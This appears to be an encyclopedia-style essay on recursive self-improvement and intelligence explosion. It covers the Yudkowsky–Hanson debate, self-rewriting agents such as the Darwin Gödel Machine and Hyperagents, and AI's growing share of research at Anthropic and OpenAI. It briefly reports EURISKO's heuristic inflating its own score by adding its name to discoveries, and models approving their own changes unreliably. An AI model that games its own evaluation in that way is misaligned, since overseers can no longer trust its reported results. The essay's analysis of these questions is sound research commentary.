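3. An AI can read, copy and change whatever produces its thinking, so its gains reach the improver.
4. When designers become more intelligent by some percentage, the minds they can design become more intelligent by at least the same percentage.
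5. The rounds of improvement are short enough, and go on long enough, to take the AI far beyond people.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI, unlike an organization of people such as a hospital, could use its gains to make its own mind larger, faster or better designed, and so become better at making further improvements. Some of these changes would need no new chip factory, since the AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers.

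The philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, and that each AI then designs the next. If the whole advantage carries over, every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and the tenth is 2.6 times as intelligent as people. If only half of it carries over, the second generation is about 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is about 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and intelligence levels off about 21% above the human level. The thesis is hard to test because nobody has a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a clear meaning.

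Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into design divided by the difficulty of the next gain. Bostrom expected progress to speed up once most of the effort came from the system itself, because each gain would then add to the effort. The idea production function also weighs research effort against rising difficulty, so whether an AI could avoid these limits depends on how fast the difficulty rises and can't be settled from premises about the AI's nature.

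Yudkowsky treats this as an open problem. He describes a future in which an intelligence explosion fizzles because millions of minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's accomplish only slightly more than one. He leans against this outcome, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better minds don't become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns brains in a changing environment, so it may be weak evidence about how hard it is to improve software.

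### What can an AI change about itself?

Cognitive self-modification means that a system changes the code, weights or training that produce its own thinking. Today's leading AI systems run on language models, whose abilities lie in their weights, billions of numbers learned in training. An ordinary program around the model, called a scaffold or harness, holds the model's instructions, gives it tools, stores its notes and checks its results.

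The scaffold is the easiest part to change, because an edit takes minutes and is easy to undo, but the model itself stays the same. A model can also write its own training data and then train on it, as a 2025 system called SEAL does. It can change the code that runs the training. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that AI has improved pieces of code that control how quickly a model trains. Finally, a model can help design a successor, which a company trains from scratch over weeks or months on many chips.

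Good imagined a machine that designs its successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. People, AI agents, automatic tests and computers can form the loop together, if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Schlak wrote in July 2026 that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

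Editing its own weights would be the closest an AI could come to redesigning a brain, but it can't tell what to change just by reading them. Unlike a line in a program, which usually has a visible purpose, a single weight takes part in many abilities, and each ability is spread over a great many weights. Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large model, and the model has no better view of its own weights than they do.

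An AI can still change some of its weights and test the result. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, with the training tools switched off. The model was given graded answers to practice math problems and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

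The Rio Times also reports a larger gain from the same month. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, raising its score on a test of 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit was so small that it probably brought out an ability the model already had. GPT-6 Astra was also working on a much simpler system than itself, an advantage no system has when it modifies itself.

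Self-modification of this kind resembles a firm's research. The system proposes changes, tests them and keeps the ones that work. Like a firm, it therefore has to spend resources on testing, including on changes that fail, though it can usually run the tests much faster.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried recursive self-improvement in software long before language models. His program EURISKO, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of them suggested new heuristics and could be applied to any heuristic, including themselves. In this way "investigate extreme cases" led to "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO worked on chip design and on fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In 1981 it won a Traveller tournament without having played a person before. Lenat gave himself about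 60% of the credit for the win.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. It could change the rules it used to change its rules, more directly than people or natural selection can. Yet each improvement led to too few others, and the program stalled even though Lenat regularly removed bad heuristics by hand.

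Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO lacked insight, because its changes were either blind or the product of some simple procedure, with no general understanding to let it skip thousands of bad options. Lenat concluded that it lacked knowledge, and he spent much of the rest of his career on Cyc, a huge database of common sense. In both explanations, the problem was what stayed fixed. EURISKO could change its rules freely, but it depended on Lenat for its basic concepts in each field and could not learn from books.

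EURISKO also did not judge its own changes reliably. It scored each heuristic for usefulness, and one new heuristic's score quickly rose almost to the top. Lenat found that this heuristic looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Companies have the same problem when managers take credit for other people's work.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models have some of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked, and they can write programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to revive the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. His program would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

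The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it joins the archive. A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source programs, took about two weeks.

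The agents learned to view files by line instead of whole, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best one. The language model and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents never changed. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best independently checked, human-designed open-source agent. Much of the gain brought a deliberately simple agent up to a standard that others had reached, so it looks a little like the Indian weaving plants' gain from consultants. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the system did much better than the human-designed agent it was compared with.

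The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive let it keep a version that scored worse than its parent and continue to work from it, while keeping the better one as well. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent included two such versions. Organizations lack this ability, so a company that reorganizes and does worse for a year usually reverses the change or lives with it.

Two later systems changed how the search works. Liu, Liu and colleagues noticed in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) that agents had been learning from one failed attempt at a time. They let an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which people had written by hand for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

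| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and workflow | Model, method of proposing changes, choice of parents | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| | | | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Tools and workflow | Model, methods of comparing attempts and choosing parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
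| | | | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Hyperagents | Tools, workflow and method of proposing changes | Model, tasks, scoring, choice of parents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| | | | Predicting whether conferences accept papers | 0% | 71.0% |

The systems can't be ranked by their scores because they ran on different models. The Mendel Gödel Machine, with a 2026 model, started at 68.3% on SWE-bench, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, with a 2024 model, finished at 50.0%. The starting programs may have differed too, but using a newer model seems to have raised the score more than 80 rounds of rewriting did. The starting score of 0% for Hyperagents also exaggerates its gain, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

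### Did the improver get better?

A higher score on programming tasks shows that an agent improved, but recursive improvement also requires the agent to have become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the Darwin Gödel Machine by having the original agent rewrite the code every time, instead of letting improved agents rewrite themselves. Gains then tapered off quickly, so at least some of the full system's later progress came from improved agents being better at making improvements.

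But being good at programming is not the same as being good at improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which came between the Darwin and Mendel versions, found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so the system chose parents by their descendants' scores. This change and the comparisons in the Mendel version were both useful improvements to the method of improvement, Engelbart's C activity, but people came up with them.

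Hyperagents gives the best evidence of a system improving its own method. Zhang and colleagues evolved agents on predicting paper acceptances and training simulated robots, then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In a typical run of 50 rounds, the original improver produced no agent that scored above zero, while the evolved improver produced one that scored 63%. Transferring only the evolved improver worked about as well as transferring the whole system, while transferring only the part that solved the tasks led to a score of 10%. The evolved improvers had learned to record scores for each version and keep notes on what had worked, as any well-run laboratory does.

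The advantage shrank when both systems had longer to work. After 200 rounds in which each could keep rewriting its own method, the system with the head start reached 64% and the one without it 61%, a difference that chance could explain. Better methods got the system to roughly the same level sooner. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*SpecRSI*, another 2026 system, trained an improver on its own completed searches. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that the original improver raised a program's score by 5.7 percentage points, while the updated one raised the same program's score by 6.9, about a fifth more. If the gain grew by a fifth every round, it would double in four rounds. But both improvers started from the same program, so the comparison doesn't show how much harder a second round would be after the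 first had made the easy changes.

Measuring an improver is also slow and expensive. Testing a coding agent takes one set of programming tasks, but testing an improver takes a whole search, in which many agents each attempt a set of tasks and chance affects every step. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. When a rewritten agent took over the rewriting, it continued to find improvements, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to distinguish it clearly from the strong agent it was meant to beat. Software speeds up feedback on ordinary work much more than feedback on getting better at improving, so AI systems face a milder form of the problem that organizations have with C activity.

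The systems that rewrite only their scaffolds are much like a firm, in that they can reorganize, add tools and keep better records, but the mind doing the work stays the same. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that such self-modification levels off if the set of changes the system can reach is effectively fixed, and may run away if that set keeps expanding. It warns that frozen weights don't prove the set is fixed, since a system may be able to write new code that opens up further changes. The leveling off in these experiments is therefore no evidence that an AI able to redesign its own model would also level off, but it does suggest that access to its own code isn't enough for an AI to keep improving.

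### Who checks the changes?

A system that approves its own changes may stop too early or never stop. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment that let language models rewrite their own instructions and decide what counted as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, stopped in every run, typically after one to three rounds. The older GPT-4o almost never stopped, and in one run it continued for 101 rounds, adding items such as "crisis de-escalation frameworks". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the plateau in current self-improvement to unreliable self-judgment, since a model can't predict well how a change to itself will turn out.

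Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is the main obstacle to autonomous systems. People still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and if the AI can't tell good results from bad, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and need only refinement. He put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it.

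### Is intelligence one thing?

Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single thing that such an AI could improve. He has compared a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness". People make better tea, cars and laws, but nobody expects one mechanism to explain all of these improvements. If intelligence is a name for many separate skills, an AI that improves one must start again on the next, as a firm does.

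One critic replied that "betterness" has no mechanism, while intelligent behavior must come from some mechanism, and improving that mechanism could raise performance on many tasks. Large language models support the critic to some degree, because training on more data with more computing power improved them at a wide range of tasks at once. Hanson accepts that their range is impressive, but his *Foom Update*, written before the Darwin Gödel Machine, points out that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement"; companies had improved them by spending more.

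Improvements that AI agents make to themselves have carried over unevenly to new tasks. Liu and colleagues took agents that had evolved on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. The Mendel version scored 10 points more than the agent it had started from, and the Huxley version scored 3.4 points less. Hyperagents carried its gains from reviewing and robotics to mathematics grading, but it did so through a method of keeping records, which is closer to good management than to higher general intelligence.

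Hanson's other objection is that large companies are already superhuman in a useful sense, yet they improve slowly. They can design an airliner, which no individual can, and they have tried for a century to become better at improving. The usual reply is that a company's gains never reach its members' brains. Yudkowsky illustrated this in the 2008 debate by suggesting that things might have gone differently if every click of Engelbart's mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

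Another participant in that debate asked why only changes to the mind's architecture should count as recursive, since innovations such as writing also helped people improve everything else, yet rarely changed growth rates. This is a fair objection to defining "recursive" so narrowly, but a weaker one to the prediction about growth. Nobody has seen a mind that could redesign itself well, so history can't show whether doing so would change the growth rate.

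### Do organizations already meet the premises?

In a LessWrong essay of late 2012, Sebastian Benthall argued that many organizations have the skills to enhance their own thinking, since they can hire analysts and pay for AI research. He counted an organization's computers as part of it. Luke Muehlhauser objected that no organization is better than people at everything people do, from composing music to proving theorems. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count.

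His answer is reasonable for a firm that wants to sell shoes, but the explosion argument needs only the skill of designing better minds, which an AI laboratory has and a shoe company doesn't. Benthall later wrote that both sides agreed that organizations improve themselves recursively, and that the remaining question was whether their improvement has a much lower ceiling than an AI's. Organizations also only partly meet the premise that they can change whatever produces their thinking. They can read and copy their software but not their staff, so how far they meet it depends on how much of their thinking the software does.

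### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that the premises about growth have too little support. An intelligence explosion would be an extraordinary event, so those who predict one should provide strong evidence. The available evidence points toward slower growth. Ideas become harder to find; sustaining Moore's law, for example, has taken a growing number of researchers. More computing power often brings less than proportional gains in ability. One part of the process that can't improve may hold back all the rest.

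Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. Chip research kept getting harder, yet its returns stayed well above the threshold at which a loop can speed up. The central estimates for AI research are somewhat above that threshold too. Thorstad's argument is stronger as a demand for evidence. The AI estimates are so close to the threshold that the true returns could easily be below it, and a loop that feeds back only half of its gains would slow down even at the highest of these estimates.

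Bottlenecks are harder for an AI to avoid this way. If half the time in each round of AI research goes to running experiments on a fixed number of chips, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast only cuts the round's length by about half. After that, it can go faster only by designing experiments that use less compute or by needing fewer of them.

Self-improving systems already do some of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried each new agent on ten tasks and gave more tasks only to those that passed. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that decides which changes to carry forward without using task scores. It inspects the code of the changes and combines those that fit together. Such shortcuts save time, but they rely on the system's own judgment of its changes, and any mistake it misses carries over to every later version.

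## What happens when an organization's researchers are AI systems?

The coding agents that rewrote their own tools worked on small laboratory tests. At the largest AI companies, language models now do part of the research for their successors. These companies come closer than any earlier organization to UberTool, Robin Hanson's imaginary firm that improves its tools in private. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three models that it had not yet released in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Its staff were already working with the strongest of its internal models. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic also sells its tools, and people still run the research.

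### Workers that are software

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He gave himself a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work.

Patel's main point is that a company could copy an AI worker with all its skills, judgment and unwritten knowledge, which no firm can do with its people. A company with one AI as good as its best engineer could run a million copies of it. It could also copy a whole team that works well and give each copy a different project. Training would cost much less per worker. A hospital that spends $10,000 teaching a nurse a new procedure must spend it again for the next nurse, but a company that spends $10 million improving a model and runs a million copies pays $10 per copy.

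Copies of an AI researcher could pool what they learn. Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialized versions of itself and later absorbs what they found, much as Tesla's driving software learns from the data of millions of drivers. Companies can't yet merge experience this freely, and today's agents mostly pass on what they learn as notes, code or data for the next round of training.

A company that trains a better model can also upgrade all its AI workers at once. Staff turnover limits what a hospital can gain from training, but the company loses no skills that way, and it can keep running the old model for any task the new one does worse. The rounds of improvement are also shorter. Anthropic's three models came within about four months, while the Indian weaving plants took years to show a second round.

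Copies of an AI researcher still need chips to run on. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at list prices, in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth of users reached $23,000 or more. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, though OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models than it charges customers.

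A million copies of one engineer would share blind spots, so they would probably duplicate each other's work even more than human researchers do.

Patel expects AI workers to pursue the firm's goals without the usual conflicts between employees and owners. That looks optimistic so far, because AI workers need supervisors, who for now are mostly people. OpenAI paused some of its training work to strengthen security, testing and monitoring after what it called the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Between January and September, the human working time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, growing faster after the incident.

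Following Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that AI firms, like human ones, must test their internal plans against an outside measure of success, which in a market is profit and loss. That test depends on customers' decisions, which faster planning does not speed up.

### How much of the work AI does

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

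Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the strongest Claude model, as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, software developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI but believed it had sped them up. By early 2026 developers were probably working faster with AI, but METR (2026) had only very weak evidence of how much faster. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

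Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much value it adds. Suppose that a researcher used to make one chart a day, which took an hour. With AI each chart takes six minutes, so she makes ten. She now does ten hours of chart-making in one, but she used to skip the other nine charts because they weren't worth an hour each. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said that AI had raised the value by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR gives reasons to suspect that even this is too high.

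Anthropic's controlled tests avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is weak evidence of how much faster a real training run could get.

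In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

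Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the wrong next step, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can often catch a researcher's mistake, but they don't yet match the researchers' best decisions.

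OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks from its researchers that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

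| Kind of work | Share that agents finished on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its agents' success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A researcher who learns what agents are good at will hand over more of that work, and the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. The rate also covers only delegated tasks, so agents that finish 46% of them on their own may be doing far less than 46% of the research.

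### Long tasks in tests and at work

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

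At OpenAI, agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours. METR's figure for the best public models, from nearly the same month, was roughly nine times as long. METR's tasks have answers that are easy to check, while OpenAI's come from researchers' daily work, where the goal may be unclear and the relevant information may not be written down. OpenAI also estimated the length of the tasks and whether the agents had succeeded.

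The technology writer Ramez Naam cites this gap as evidence against forecasts of imminent runaway progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI and Google's internal data that AI completes much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and a change in the work that researchers delegate could also affect this figure. But Naam's objection is valid against reading 27 hours as the length of a job that a company can delegate without supervision.

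Others doubt the measure itself. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledged in its original study. They can be scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and don't require working with others. The estimates are also imprecise. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for one model was 5 to 66 hours.

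None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Code, completed tasks and hours of agent work are inputs to research, and a company could double all of them without training a better model any sooner. OpenAI cautioned that more code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress (*OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). The economic studies had the same problem, since firms' spending and patents rose for decades while growth did not.

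### Has progress itself sped up?

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview about 15 of its staff. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct evidence so far on whether using AI systems as researchers speeds up an AI company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's evidence included Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high as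 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

If 80% of a 1.9-fold speedup comes from AI, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In the feedback formula, where growth is g/(1 − k), that corresponds to a k of about 0.4. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup gives a k between about 0.2 and 0.6. This is about what the Indian and Italian factories achieved, though they needed most of a decade and Anthropic needed a year. The estimate may be too low because the formula applies to a loop that has had time to settle, and this one has not. An AI company's k can also rise as AI takes over more of the work.

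METR noted that progress before October 2025, its baseline, may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline mixes a slow period with a faster one. Some of the doubling may therefore come from the switch to reasoning models, which would have sped up progress even if people had done all the research.

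OpenAI's numbers fit this suspicion. According to iXBT, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the same index since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, and Epoch AI's baseline starts after the first reasoning models appeared. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI's trend includes other companies and doesn't show how fast OpenAI was improving before. But OpenAI's agents worked 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May, and nothing suggests that its models were improving anywhere near 11 times as fast.

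Outsiders can't check most of the Anthropic evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, though METR says that much of this material could be interpreted in several ways. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic's secrecy is like UberTool's, except that Anthropic also gives a safety reason for it. Because of this secrecy, the best case for a self-improving organization depends on METR's judgment.

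### Amdahl's law

Suppose a change to a company's software takes four days to write and one day to check. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, writing takes 0.4 days and checking still takes a day, so the whole job takes 1.4 days instead of 5, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, checking would still take a day, so the job would be only five times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

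speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does 50% or 80% of the work, making it faster soon stops helping, and the company gains more by widening the range of work that AI can do. But near full automation, going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so automating the last few percent of human work matters more than automating all the rest. An AI company could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones within a short time, even if its models improved steadily. A hospital can't get close to full automation, because so much of its work is physical or depends on patients recovering.

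Anthropic has already run into the problem in the example. As its staff produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before a person merges it. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Employees with capable models also proposed far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue, so deciding among them became harder.

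The law also helps reconcile seemingly contradictory numbers. People using Anthropic's strongest internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because it came from quick polls and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. Even if the employees were right, the company's pace might only double. That would happen if the work they sped up made up 55% of what it takes to build a better model and the rest, such as waiting for experiments, went no faster.

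Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but companies can change it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself on the forum LessWrong, applied this point to the eightfold rise in code. If coding had been half of an engineer's work, and every line still needed the same amount of other work, then even instant coding could only have doubled the output of code. Since output rose eightfold, either AI sped up the other work too, or engineers moved to projects that need more code for each hour of thought, or much of the new code is worth less. Probably all three happened. In April 2026 alone, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, which is more time than anyone would have spent.

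The work left to people is largely judgment. According to Infobae, staff at OpenAI credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining staff (who work on the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff who work on later training and safety still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

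Anthropic argues that people's advantage in choosing research directions matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI is incremental: researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If AI does that work, each person can direct much more of it. This is a good reason to expect the company to work faster, but not to expect runaway gains. People would still choose directions at human speed, so the company could keep accelerating only if their share of the work kept shrinking.

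### Returns to AI research

If AI eventually does all the work of AI researchers, whether AI progress explodes depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. The threshold is 1, and published estimates for AI software fall on both sides of it. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in a 2025 model of such an explosion. Epoch AI's estimates for separate kinds of software are also mixed, with the chess program Stockfish below 1. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues collected run from 1.2 to 1.9.

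These numbers come from years when companies added both people and chips. Anyone who counts only the people will credit them with progress that the extra chips made possible, and so overestimate r. It is also unclear whether returns measured while people did the research would hold for millions of AI researchers working at once.

Even if r is above 1, the loop speeds up only if enough of each gain goes back into research effort, and there is a dispute over whether limited computing power would prevent this. AI research consists largely of training models with some change and seeing whether they do better. Better software lets a company run more and smarter AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't provide more chips for their experiments.

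One way to model this is to assume that research effort depends on both thinking and computing power, and that doubling both doubles the effort. Let a be the weight on thinking. If doubling the software's capability doubles the amount of thinking while the chips stay the same, research effort rises by a factor of 2^a. The feedback share θ then equals a, and k equals r times a.

| Weight on thinking, a | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 | r = 3.6 |
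|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

With equal weights on thinking and computing, the gains die out at the central estimates of r, though only barely when r is 1.9. With a 70% weight on thinking, they run away if r is 1.9 but not if it is 1.2. Nobody knows r or the weight on thinking well enough to say which cell describes a real company.

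The model leaves out two important possibilities, which have opposite effects. First, beyond some point, thinking and computing may not substitute for each other at all. A thousand brilliant researchers sharing one small cluster would soon be waiting for results, and k would fall toward zero however good they became. Second, better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers learn to train a model of a given quality with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The effective computing power for experiments then grows with capability, and θ moves back toward 1.

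Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If a change that helps a small model nearly always helps a large one, a company can test thousands of ideas with little computing power and needs few large runs. If the important effects appear only at full size, every useful test takes much of the company's computing power, and more efficient software only leads the company to train a larger model on the same chips. Claude's agents found a method for supervising stronger models that didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized ones, which suggests that small experiments can mislead.

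METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic, including computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of one that would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. This is the best-informed judgment available, but METR says it isn't confident, and that its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed data. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the judgment. OpenAI's September report instead suggests that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but OpenAI linked this to both greater use of its coding agent and a larger supply of chips, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

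OpenAI surveyed 101 of its researchers about how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how many of its people. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the people. This is evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, in which computing power is the only thing holding research back, because researchers would then have no reason to trade any of it for more thinking. The answers don't show that agents could make up for a much greater shortage of computing power, and hypothetical choices are weak evidence, as are researchers' estimates of their own speed.

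### How far the gains might go

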